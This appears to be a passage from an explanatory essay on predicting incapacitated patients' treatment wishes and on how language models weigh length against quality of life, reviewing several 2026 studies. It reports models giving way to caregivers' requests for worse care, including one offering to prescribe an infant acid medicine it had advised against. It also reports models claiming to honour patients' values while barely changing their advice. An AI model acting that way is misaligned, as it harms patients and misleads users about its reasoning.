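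The usual estimate is that surrogates correctly predict a patient's preference 68% of the time, on questions where a coin toss would often be right half the time. The estimate comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a review of 16 studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, those studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios were about life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. The 68% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well surrogates would predict choices like the invented patient's, between six years with an impairment (option A) and four and a half in full health (option B).

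*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* notes, in summarising the review, that surrogates chosen by the patient predicted her preferences no better than legally assigned next of kin. Having discussed her treatment preferences beforehand made no significant difference either. But results vary between studies. In research on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found agreement between 33% and 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of those studies, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences with her were considerably more accurate, and in another, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher.

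Surrogates may also be influenced by what they would want themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment.

### Predicting from other people or from the patient's own words

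The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, record facts such as their age and sex, and look for correlations. A hospital could then enter an unconscious patient's details and get the choice that similar people most often make. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), which Rid and Wendler co-wrote, cites evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic data could be as accurate as surrogates.

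That would be a low standard for trade-offs between length and quality of life, because the surveys described earlier found that demographic facts explain little of how people differ. Critics also object that a prediction based on the patient's age and sex, even a correct one, has nothing to do with her own reasons.

To meet this objection, Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised* predictor in 2024. Developers would *fine-tune* a large language model, meaning train it further, on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and social media. The family or doctors would then ask the model which treatment the patient would want. Some versions would collect better data in advance, for example by having an AI model interview her at length about her medical values, or by asking her to choose between treatments in a series of concrete cases.

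Earp and colleagues had not finished and tested a prototype when they wrote their 2026 paper. They are not neutral about the idea, and one of them owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors. But they quote another bioethicist's advice to "build them and find out", and acknowledge that only experiments can settle whether the idea works.

### What the early predictors achieve

Two critics of the proposal, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, developed the best-known prototype with their collaborators. It uses machine learning but not a fine-tuned language model. Earp and colleagues quote the developers' 2025 report in *NEJM AI*, which gives an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, similar to or better than typical estimates for surrogates.

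In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on trade-offs closer to the invented patient's. They used real answers from a discrete choice experiment with people who had had cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 correctly 70.5% of the time.

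GPT-4 did much worse with fewer examples. Given five sample choices, it predicted 53% of the rest correctly, hardly better than a coin toss. Given ten, it predicted 64%, and further examples helped little. It was more accurate when the two treatments differed more obviously. Patients are more likely to need help with close choices, so its accuracy may overstate how useful the predictions would be.

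*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the team's May 2026 follow-up, describes earlier results of about 70% as predictions of *average* choices, from data in which preferences hardly varied. For the new study, the team generated 605 synthetic patients with varied preferences, based on a study of which donor kidneys people would accept. The kidneys differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would wait for them. GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of held-back choices after seeing one earlier choice by the same patient, and 80.0% after seeing five.

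This is better evidence of personalisation, but most of the accuracy was present after a single example. If most patients would prefer the same one of the two kidneys, a model could predict well while learning very little about each person. Synthetic patients are also more consistent than real ones, because a statistical formula with fixed weights produces all their answers.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for language models. Its respondents judged which patient should receive a kidney, a moral question about other people. Showing language models 20 of a respondent's answers led to little or no consistent improvement in predicting the rest. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 answers predicted about 82% of that person's other choices, so the answers contained enough information about the person, but the language models failed to use it.

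Earp and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because of a non-medical study in which language models simulated 1,052 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. They write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But, as they explain elsewhere, the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, for example, the simulation would have matched 68% of their answers, which is the usual figure for surrogates. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

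### Knowing what most people want

A model can predict people's choices fairly well while knowing almost nothing about them. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 2,907 American adults who read pairs of life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, chose between the same stories, with a prompt that described the person only as an adult living in the United States.

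GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice did. The table below converts the study's correlations into the percentage of choices predicted correctly. The rows about "true" preferences are estimates from the study's statistical model, in which people answer at random about 30% of the time and otherwise choose what they really prefer.

| What the prediction is based on | Choices predicted correctly |
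|---|---|
| Another respondent's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4's choice | 66–68% |
| The majority's true preference | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| The person's own true preference | 85% |

Even someone who knew a person's true preference would predict their answer correctly only 85% of the time, because half of the random answers would go the other way. On average, 80% of people truly preferred the more popular life and 20% the other. Someone who always predicted the majority's preference would be right about 71% of the time (0.8 × 85% plus 0.2 × 15%). Predicting from another respondent's answer would be less accurate, since that respondent may have answered at random or belong to the minority. GPT-5.4 answered more consistently than respondents did and agreed with the majority in an estimated 86 to 92% of cases.

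A predictor could gain 14 points, from 71% to 85%, by knowing the individual. GPT-5.4 gained almost none of this, even when Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it more information about each respondent. They told it the respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, then added answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how important it was to live a long life and whether the person would rather die than live with debilitating pain. The information changed the model's choices but didn't bring them meaningfully closer to the respondent's. The researchers say that revealing the preferences of specific individuals is beyond what their study can establish.

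The tasks were different, so these percentages do not show that the medical predictors are only predicting what most people want, but an accuracy of around 70% is compatible with that. To show that a predictor can identify what an individual patient wants, researchers should compare it with a rule that predicts the most common answer for everyone. If six in ten people in the invented patient's position wanted option B, a program that always predicted B would be right 60% of the time but wrong about every patient who wanted A.

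GPT-5.4 also did not perfectly match the typical American. Relative to income, its answers gave a longer life 44% more weight than respondents' answers did when it answered directly, a difference that could be due to chance, and 126% more when it reasoned first. A hospital that used the reasoning version to represent an average patient might give too much weight to length of life. The study's estimates of how people valued good health were too imprecise to show whether the same is true when the alternative is better health.

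### Rare refusals

Overall accuracy can also hide the mistakes that matter most. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a drug that dissolves blood clots, and their surrogates predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But only five patients said they would refuse the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. They also wrongly predicted that four other patients would refuse.

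A program that predicted "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the surrogates, but it would have missed every refusal. The researchers also calculated *kappa*, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For this question it was only 0.18.

Developers who select a predictor for its overall accuracy may therefore choose one that ignores people with unusual wishes. They should also report how many refusals it finds and how often a predicted refusal is correct. An accuracy score gives equal weight to two kinds of mistake with different consequences. The patient dies if a doctor wrongly withholds life support. If a doctor instead treats someone who would have refused, the family may be able to stop treatment later, although the patient may suffer in the meantime.

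### Patients without a settled preference

Measuring accuracy also assumes that there is a preference to predict. In the life-story study, people who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time. Some may have been careless the first time, but others may not have preferred either life. If a patient has no settled preference, a predictor can match the answer she happened to give on the day of the study without identifying what she wants.

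A useful predictor would indicate when the evidence favours neither option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested predictions of indecision as well as firm choices, and the fitted model's accuracy was lower, at 76%. Recognising an unconscious patient's indecision would let her family consider what would be best for her without worrying about overriding a wish.

Even a firm choice may not be what a predictor should aim to predict. Earp and colleagues say that their predictor should identify the treatment most consistent with a patient's deeper values, which may not be the one she would choose. For example, they think doctors should not withhold an intravenous drug from an unconscious patient just because her terror of needles would have led her to refuse it. But the usual test compares predictions with what people say they would choose, so recommending the drug would count as an error even though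 the predictor's designers would consider it correct.

Researchers can improve the test somewhat by studying people who are close to losing capacity, as Earp and colleagues suggest. They would predict these patients' preferences from older data, then compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. Earp and colleagues admit that this can't fully solve the problem, since a serious illness may change what a person wants.

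### Are personalised predictors unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised patient preference predictors (P4s) fail whether or not the patient has left useful evidence. If the patient's messages contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should read it themselves. If the messages contain none, a fine-tuned model will still produce an answer, based on general patterns in its original training data, and the family may mistake this guess for evidence of the patient's own wishes.

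Marchegiani imagines a woman called Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but completely paralysed. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers withdrawing life support from paralysed people a sin, and she often repeated this view to her family. More recently, she privately told a friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgment. A model fine-tuned on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, since training removes information about when she wrote something, to whom and why.

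Marchegiani would instead use AI to search Alice's messages and show her family the relevant passages word for word, with dates, sources and links. The AI would list evidence for and against life support separately, and the family and doctors would weigh it. Marchegiani concedes that this "retriever" creates greater privacy risks than a predictor, because relatives might read about an affair while looking for Alice's views on paralysis. The retriever may also leave them undecided, although she considers it a strength that they see evidence on both sides.

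Earp and colleagues finished their paper before hers appeared, but they answer similar objections. Critics had already warned that a fine-tuned model might revert to common opinions from its original training. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the patient's data influence the model. They also argue that critics should compare a predictor with existing surrogates, who often guess wrongly, rather than with certainty. Even an imperfect predictor could be an improvement for patients who have no surrogate.

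They add that a predictor could give reasons that people can check. In their example, it cites an email that a man wrote on a certain date in 1990, saying he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. This reply supports Marchegiani's position more than theirs. A language model can make up a convincing email, so someone has to find the original. Once it is found, the family can read it and doesn't need the prediction.

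Still, her argument leaves out an important kind of evidence. Suppose a woman answered 20 questions about treatment before losing capacity, but none matches the decision her doctors now face. Her family may not be able to work out from the individual answers how she would weigh two extra years against severe pain. A statistical model could estimate that from all 20 together, as the fitted model did in the kidney study. The estimate would be based on evidence about her as an individual, and would add something that a search could not. This is a good argument for predictors built on deliberate answers to relevant questions, but a much weaker argument for fine-tuning a model on years of emails and social media posts.

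A sensible system could both show the family everything relevant the patient said and make a prediction, but only if she had made enough comparable choices to support one. It should also show how often similar predictions were right for people who disagreed with the majority. Marchegiani warns that a fine-tuned model could write in the patient's own style. Relatives who read "please just let me go" in a familiar voice could easily take it for her actual wish.

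### Patients who can speak for themselves

All these proposals are for patients who have lost the capacity to decide. Earp and colleagues want hospitals to introduce predictors only as support for human decision-makers, with consent for each type of data. Surrogates seem to want the same. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but they thought surrogates should decide how to use the results. Some worried that institutions might use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what she would have chosen.

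If the patient can answer, an adviser should compare the predictor with asking her, not with her husband's guess. A predictor that is right 80% of the time would be wrong about one in five patients who could have corrected it. If her own answers are unstable, she needs clearer information or more time, which a prediction doesn't provide. A prediction could also stop her from thinking the decision through if the recommendation seems to come from someone who already knows her.

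A chatbot that keeps earlier conversations could easily take this shortcut. Suppose the invented patient once wrote that her father's last years in a wheelchair were miserable. A model might infer that she would give up years of life to avoid an impairment, and recommend option B without mentioning the inference. It would do better to remind her of the remark and ask whether she feels the same about her own situation. She may have been upset about his care home, or she may since have met wheelchair users who enjoy their lives.

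Prediction can still save a competent patient some work, provided she checks the result. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor could draft an *advance directive*, a document stating what treatment someone would want if she could no longer decide. The patient would then approve or change each answer. Few people complete these documents, and a draft might encourage more to do so. But someone who is tired or trusts the software may sign without reading carefully, and her doctors would later treat the model's guesses as her instructions. It would be safer to leave the most important questions blank for her to answer, such as whether she would accept life support with severe brain damage.

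## What AI models recommend by default and when told a patient's values

A chatbot can advise a patient without asking about her values or predicting them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical dilemmas in which a doctor could defend either of two options. In one version, the models could decline to choose, but about 99% of their answers still recommended one option. So if the invented patient asks whether to take six years with an impairment or four and a half in full health, without saying anything else about herself, she will probably get a recommendation. The recommendation will depend on the model's *default orientation*, which is how aggressive or cautious its advice is when it doesn't know what the patient wants.

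### Two patients and thirteen statements

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested what models recommend both by default and when told a patient's values. He took two short case descriptions from the notes of staff who coordinate care for Medicaid patients. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. He gave both cases to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on 10 February 2026.

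Each model received 13 versions of each case, for a total of 104 trials. One version gave no patient preferences, and the other 12 each added a sentence or so from the patient. These statements formed six opposing pairs about autonomy, length against quality of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural or conventional remedies. The models had to make a recommendation, score its aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and report whether they had taken the patient's values into account.

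In every readable answer, every model reported that it had taken the patient's values into account, but scores moved by an average of only 0.5 points (Gemini 3 Pro) to 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1). Basu counts 4 points as the largest possible shift, so the models moved 13% to 27% of the maximum. His text also gives 3% to 7%, which contradicts his own index. He seems to have divided by four twice.

Basu considers this a form of misalignment, because a model may reassure people that it considered their values while hardly changing its advice. The worry is reasonable, but his averages are weak evidence for it. The prompt told the models to integrate any stated preferences into their reasoning, so their claims to have done so mean little. The averages also include statements that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness, such as a wish to hear all the options. Finally, a model can move four points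 only if it starts at 1 or 5. Claude's default was 2.0, so it could go down by one point at most.

### Patients who want length and patients who want quality

The results are clearer for the pair of statements about length and quality. One patient says that "quality of life matters more than length of life", and the other wants to live as long as possible, even with heavy side effects. The table shows average scores calculated from the shifts that Basu published.

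| Model | No preference stated | Puts quality first | Wants the longest life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

All four models scored 4.0 for the patient who wanted the longest life (DeepSeek-R1's score is from one case, because its other answer was unreadable). Their scores varied more for the patient who put quality first. Gemini 3 Pro's score didn't change for her, although it reported that her values had influenced its recommendation. Still, the gap between the two patients was 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and 3 points for DeepSeek-R1, so the models responded to patients' values a good deal more on this subject than the overall averages suggest.

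The first column applies to patients who say nothing about their values. Claude and Gemini scored such a patient much like one who put quality of life first, whereas GPT-5.2 scored her more like one who wanted the longest life. Two women with the same illness could get advice suited to opposite priorities if they used different chatbots. Stating values seems to reduce this difference. GPT-5.2 was 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude by default, but 0.65 points more on average across all 13 versions.

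These scores support few further conclusions. Neither case clearly required anyone to give up years of life, and a cautious answer about chest discomfort may reflect a view about unnecessary tests rather than quality of life. The models also graded their own advice, and no doctor checked whether a recommendation scored 2 was gentler than one scored 4. Basu ran each version once and calls the study a pilot. He plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and clinicians who rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

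The statements themselves are also a problem, because neither specifies how much time a patient would trade for how much quality of life. The interviews with older patients suggested that someone can rate comfort above a longer life and still be unwilling to give up any time. A model that responded strongly to "quality matters more" could push such a patient towards a shorter life that she would refuse if someone described the choice to her in months.

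### Prompts that ask for more attention to values

Basu also tested six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on the chest discomfort case. With the original prompt, four of the eight statements that should have affected aggressiveness moved the score in the expected direction, and the average shift across all 12 statements was 0.67 points.

Making the model score each treatment against several criteria did slightly better, as did making it state its own default orientation before advising. Each change raised the count from four statements to five and the average shift to 0.92 points. Asking the model to list the patient's values first reduced the average shift to 0.58 points. Asking what it would recommend to someone with the opposite values increased the shift without improving its direction, as did giving it worked examples, such as less aggressive care for a patient who puts quality of life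 first.

The last change sent the recommendation to a second prompt that acted as an ethics auditor. It made no difference, which is unsurprising because Basu recorded the auditor's comments but didn't use them to revise the advice. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect on the scores, but with 13 answers per prompt, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

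Models' defaults can also differ from doctors' habits in more ordinary decisions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on whether patients should look after themselves, see someone in person or receive further medical resources. Most models did about as well as clinicians on the basic cases, but several recommended self-care much less often. An unnecessary clinic visit usually takes up only an afternoon, so this doesn't show how a model would weigh length of life against quality. It does show that a model can match doctors' accuracy while tending to recommend more care than they would.

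### Inferring priorities from choices

Chandak and colleagues looked at what models chose instead of using self-graded scores. A language model drafted 110 dilemmas from published cases, and physicians reviewed them and kept 50 for the test, ValuePrism. The test covers four principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good). In one dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Holding him promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

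The method estimates a model's weights from its choices. For example, when a patient refuses an effective treatment, respecting her refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while treating her does the reverse. An option gets +1 for a principle it promotes and −1 for one it violates, so respecting the refusal scores 2 points higher than treating her on autonomy and 2 points lower on beneficence. If *a* and *b* are the weights the model gives to autonomy and beneficence, the method assumes that the log-odds of respecting the refusal (the natural logarithm of the odds) are 2*a* − 2*b*. With equal weights, the model would respect the refusal half the time. If *a* is greater than *b* by 0.5, the log-odds are 1 and it would do so about 73% of the time. Software finds the four weights that best fit the choices across all 50 cases, then converts them into shares that add up to 100%.

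The researchers gave every case ten times to each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and once to each of 25 American physicians. The physicians often disagreed, typically splitting about 18 to 7. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because a single physician might also give the same answer ten times, and the 25 physicians were not asked to answer repeatedly. The difference still matters because one model advises so many people. Patients spread across 25 doctors encounter 25 sets of priorities and can get a second opinion, but if they all use the same chatbot, they get the same opinion however many times they ask.

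Chandak and colleagues found that most of those opinions were within the normal range for doctors. The inferred priorities of eight of the 12 models fell within the same distance of the physicians' pooled priorities as those of 95% of individual physicians. The other four models, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. GPT-5.2 also had the most aggressive default in Basu's test and the smallest gap between the patient who wanted length and the one who wanted quality. These are small findings from different methods, but I would expect a model with that combination to be a poor adviser for someone who prefers less treatment.

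The normal range may be too wide, though. Each physician's priorities are estimated from one answer to each of 50 questions, and random error in those answers makes physicians look more varied than they are. The weights also depend on judgements about which principles each option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the options, largely the same models were closest to and furthest from the panel, but the top principle changed for six of the 12 models. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differed from these physicians is therefore stronger than the evidence about which principle it weighted most.

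The models did respond to ethical content. Three leading models changed fewer than 9% of their recommendations when the researchers reworded the sentences about values in each case without changing their meaning, but 23% when the researchers reversed the meaning. Some of the other 77% may have been right to stay the same, since a medical reason can outweigh a changed preference. The written explanations usually mentioned principles on both sides, which again shows that a model can discuss a patient's values at length without those values having much effect on its recommendation.

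ValuePrism can't show how a model would advise the invented patient. Six impaired years and four and a half healthy ones can both be in her interest, so weighting beneficence heavily would not favour either. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What do LLMs value?* (Chandak, Healey and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring an exchange rate. The researchers had five commercial models compare pairs of blood sugar summaries from simulated people with type 1 diabetes. They checked the resulting rankings against the Glycemia Risk Index, which experts designed to reflect how clinicians weigh high and low readings.

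Newer models agreed with the index more closely than older ones, but small changes to the summaries revealed disagreements about how bad mildly low blood sugar is compared with mildly high. Two advisers can rank almost every patient the same way and still disagree when one problem has to be traded for another, and the invented patient needs advice about that kind of trade-off.

### When a relative does the talking

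The person typing may not be the patient. An adult child might describe a parent's cancer to a chatbot and say which treatment the family prefers. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026) studied what happens when the preferred option is medically worse. It tested for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with its user at the expense of good advice. It covered newer models than Basu's study or ValuePrism, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Another new model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the answers but was not tested.

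The researchers used clinical guidance to write 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked for advice and continued the conversation for up to five turns, sometimes asking for the worse option. In one case, a healthy four-month-old often spat up after feeds. Claude Sonnet 5 first explained that medicine to reduce stomach acid would not help and carried risks. When the parent asked again without reporting new symptoms, the model offered to prescribe the medicine.

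In cases where Claude Sonnet 5 had initially given appropriate advice in response to a neutral question, it gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn in 19% of conversations if the caregiver stayed neutral and 70% if the caregiver wanted the worse option. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 4% and 34%. Under pressure, Claude had switched to inappropriate advice in 7% of cases after one turn and 42% after two, so a test that stops after one answer, as Basu's did, could miss most of a persistent user's effect on a model's advice.

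The true effect may be smaller than these figures. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations and agreed with the AI judge that models gave way to the caregiver's request. But in the subset that allowed a direct comparison, the request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 17 to 20 percentage points according to the trainees, and by 47 according to the judge.

The researchers ran 112 of the cases about older people in two versions, one with the request coming from an adult child and one with it coming from the patient. Across seven models, a request for the worse option raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 31 percentage points when the patient made it and by 30 when the child did. The models were not wrong to treat the two alike, since a good adviser would have resisted the request in both situations.

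But who states a preference matters a great deal when the choice is between length and quality of life. If a woman says she would rather have four and a half healthy years, that is a strong reason to recommend them, whereas her son saying he would rather she had them is at most a clue to what she wants, which relatives often misjudge. Mishra and colleagues did not test choices in which both options were medically reasonable, but their results give little reason to expect that a model would treat the son's preference differently from hers.

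The models rarely tried to find out what the patient wanted. When an adult child asked for the worse option, the models asked about the parent's preferences, or suggested checking them, in only 14% of the final answers that the judge assessed. When the child expressed no preference, the figure was 2%.

An extra instruction helped somewhat in the cases about children. The researchers told three models that the patient was the main beneficiary of their advice and that a warning does not make an inappropriate treatment acceptable. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate under pressure fell from 65% to 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 37% to 35%, which could be due to chance. The instruction would help less in the case of the woman and her son, because its purpose is to put clinically appropriate care first and both of her options are appropriate.

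### Tests of disability bias

A model could also change its advice because of who the patient is, like the adviser who assumed a low utility for the woman with a spinal cord injury. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested for disability bias in 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. It paired 234 ordinary questions with versions that mentioned one of nine types of disability.

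When a healthcare question mentioned a disability, 43% of the answers scored at least 5% lower for quality than the answer to the same question without the disability. That figure is the share of answers that got worse, though the paper sometimes describes it as a 43% fall in quality. Some would have scored lower by chance, since two answers rarely get identical marks. The questions that mention a disability may also be harder, because advice on supporting a blind child's education requires knowledge that general advice about homework doesn't. Some of the errors were real, such as recommending captions to people who can't see, but they suggest gaps in knowledge more than a low value placed on disabled people's lives.

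Panda and colleagues measured tone, stereotyping and the quality of information, but did not ask models to choose treatments. A test of treatment advice would give a model two patients with the same cancer, prognosis and options, one of whom uses a wheelchair. If the model recommended the life-extending treatment less often to the wheelchair user, it would be giving less weight to her extra years. Researchers would then need to add a statement from her that she enjoys her life, to see whether this corrected the advice.

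### The trade-off that nobody has measured

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have measured how many years of life a model would advise patients to give up for better health. In the closest studies, Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two life stories it would prefer for itself, and Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how cancer patients would weigh survival against limits on their health. Neither study tested what the model would recommend to a patient.

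*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares which preventive services seven models and a group of physicians would prioritise for a patient, and scores their choices by the years of life they would add. This is a sensible test of whether a model can identify services that work, but it gives no credit for avoiding a treatment that would make those years worse. Developers who trained a model to do well on such a test could unintentionally push its default towards length of life.

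Researchers could fairly easily measure the trade-off by holding option B at 4.5 healthy years and varying the number of impaired years in option A until the model's recommendation changed. A model that recommended B when A offered 7 years, and A when it offered 8, would be acting as if a year with the impairment were worth about 0.56 to 0.64 of a healthy year (4.5/8 to 4.5/7). Researchers could then compare this range with the values given by the public and by people who have the impairment.

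Researchers would have to ask the same questions many times, with different impairments, prognoses and wordings, and with the options in both orders. A model might have no stable trade-off. If its implied utility jumped from 0.6 to 0.8 when the question described deaths instead of survivors, patients would need to know about that jump more than about the average. Researchers could also give the model the patient's own answer to a trade-off question and see whether its switching point moved to match. That would be a fairer test of responsiveness than Basu's, because the patient's answer would show how far the advice ought to move.

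### Labels for a model's values

In 2026 a group led by Isaac Kohane proposed in *NEJM AI* that medical AI tools carry "Values In the Model" labels, like the nutrition labels on food. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains that the labels are meant to address differences between tools, some of which may favour saving money while others favour aggressive treatment or the patient's autonomy. According to Basu, the labels would separate values about dividing resources from values about caring for individuals, including how a tool weighs quality of life. A hospital could then tell whether a cautious recommendation came from a view about patients' interests or from an insurer's wish to spend less.

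Readers of a label also need something to compare the model with. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect medical decisions from a wide range of professionals and members of the public. With such data, a label could show that a model agrees with most cardiologists but not with most patients, which would be more informative than a score of 3.5 on an unfamiliar scale.

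One label per model is probably too few. GPT-5.2 scored 4.0 for aggressiveness in Basu's heart case and 3.0 in his cancer case, and he argues that labels should therefore be specific to a field of medicine. One case from each field can't show that the field caused the difference, but a single average still looks risky. Reporting only the default score isn't enough either, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both had a default of 2.0, but only Claude's score changed when the patient put quality of life first. A useful label would report how much the advice changes for patients who want opposite things, and whether it holds up over several turns of conversation.

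A label on the underlying model could also mislead people who use it through another company's product. As the growth-hormone example showed, a line of instructions can switch a model from the doctor's priorities to the insurer's. The label would have to describe the product with that company's instructions in place, and someone would have to repeat the tests whenever the company changed the instructions or replaced the model. Basu tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and by October Mishra and colleagues were testing GPT-5.6.

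## Ethical arguments about whose values should govern advice

Tests can show how a model weighs length of life against quality, but not how it should. Some people argue for using the public's average weighting, others for the average among patients with the condition, and others for the patient's own. Most of them were arguing about health budgets, and only some of their reasons apply to advising one patient.

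### The case for the public's values

Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles and found 19 distinct arguments for using the public's valuations and 16 for using patients'. The most familiar arguments for using the public's are that taxpayers fund the care and that patients have a vested interest in how their own condition is scored. Another compares public health care to insurance. People take out insurance before they know which illness they will get, so the preferences that matter are those they have beforehand. The American panel of 1996 also appealed to a veil of ignorance, as Singer did in defending QALYs.

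Helgesson and colleagues think several of these arguments are about the wrong question. Taxpayers may be entitled to decide how to spend a health budget and still be wrong about what life on dialysis is like. The public's answers are not especially "social" either, because respondents think about their own lives, as patients would.

The vested-interest argument concerns accuracy, but Helgesson and colleagues doubt that it matters in practice. Patients' higher ratings of their own health weaken their claim to treatments that improve health but strengthen their claim to treatments that extend life.

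Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, suggest that official guidelines could require QALYs calculated from both patients' and the public's preferences. A health service would then see when the choice of source changes the result. It would still need a reason to prefer one source when a drug was good value by the patients' figures but not by the public's.

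### When nobody else's treatment is at stake

Suppose the hypothetical patient's two options, six years with an impairment (option A) and four and a half in full health (option B), cost the health service the same. The taxpayer argument then doesn't justify giving the public a say, because her choice doesn't change what taxpayers pay. The insurance argument doesn't justify it either, because someone buying insurance would presumably want advice that fits her views when she is ill, even if they have changed by then.

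The veil-of-ignorance argument now supports asking the patient. In the earlier example, where half the patients put the utility of life with the impairment at 0.65 and half at 0.89, asking each of them raised the average result from 4.62 QALYs to 4.92. Someone who didn't know which kind of patient she would be should therefore want an adviser who asks. The patient does have a vested interest, but that is a good reason to listen to her, because the life in question is hers.

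A patient can still misjudge her own condition if she has forgotten what full health was like or stopped noticing the opportunities she has lost. An adviser can remind her of these, but using the public's average valuation would replace her judgement with that of people who may make different mistakes about her condition.

### When the adviser also serves the payer

Taxpayers again have a claim when one option costs more. Suppose option A costs £10,000 more than option B, and the health service pays up to £30,000 per QALY. At the average utility of 0.77, A yields only 0.12 more QALYs than B, which justifies spending £3,600 more, so the service funds only B. For a patient whose own utility is 0.89, A would yield 0.84 more QALYs, which would justify spending £25,200 more.

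The service may have good reasons for applying one rule to everybody. But its AI model misleads this patient if it tells her that B is better for her. An honest adviser would tell her that A suits her better and that the service doesn't pay for it, so that she can appeal, pay for it herself or campaign to change the rule.

The service could instead offer A to anyone who values it enough. At £30,000 per QALY, the extra £10,000 has to buy a third of a QALY, which requires a utility of at least 0.81. A patient whose honest answer is 0.76 prefers A, so she would have a reason to say 0.81. The vested-interest objection then becomes serious, because her answer would commit other people's money. She also couldn't think aloud with an adviser that passed her answers to the payer. So the payer should decide openly which treatments to fund, using published weights, and the adviser should help her choose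 among them without reporting her values to the payer.

Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish *strategic* delegation of tasks to machines, which aims at better performance, from *economic* delegation, which aims to save resources. Economic delegation can benefit patients if it gives doctors more time with them. But a hospital that buys an AI adviser to save money may also be tempted to have it favour cheaper treatments. The growth-hormone case showed that a line of instructions can be enough to do this, so patients should know whether the instructions mention cost.

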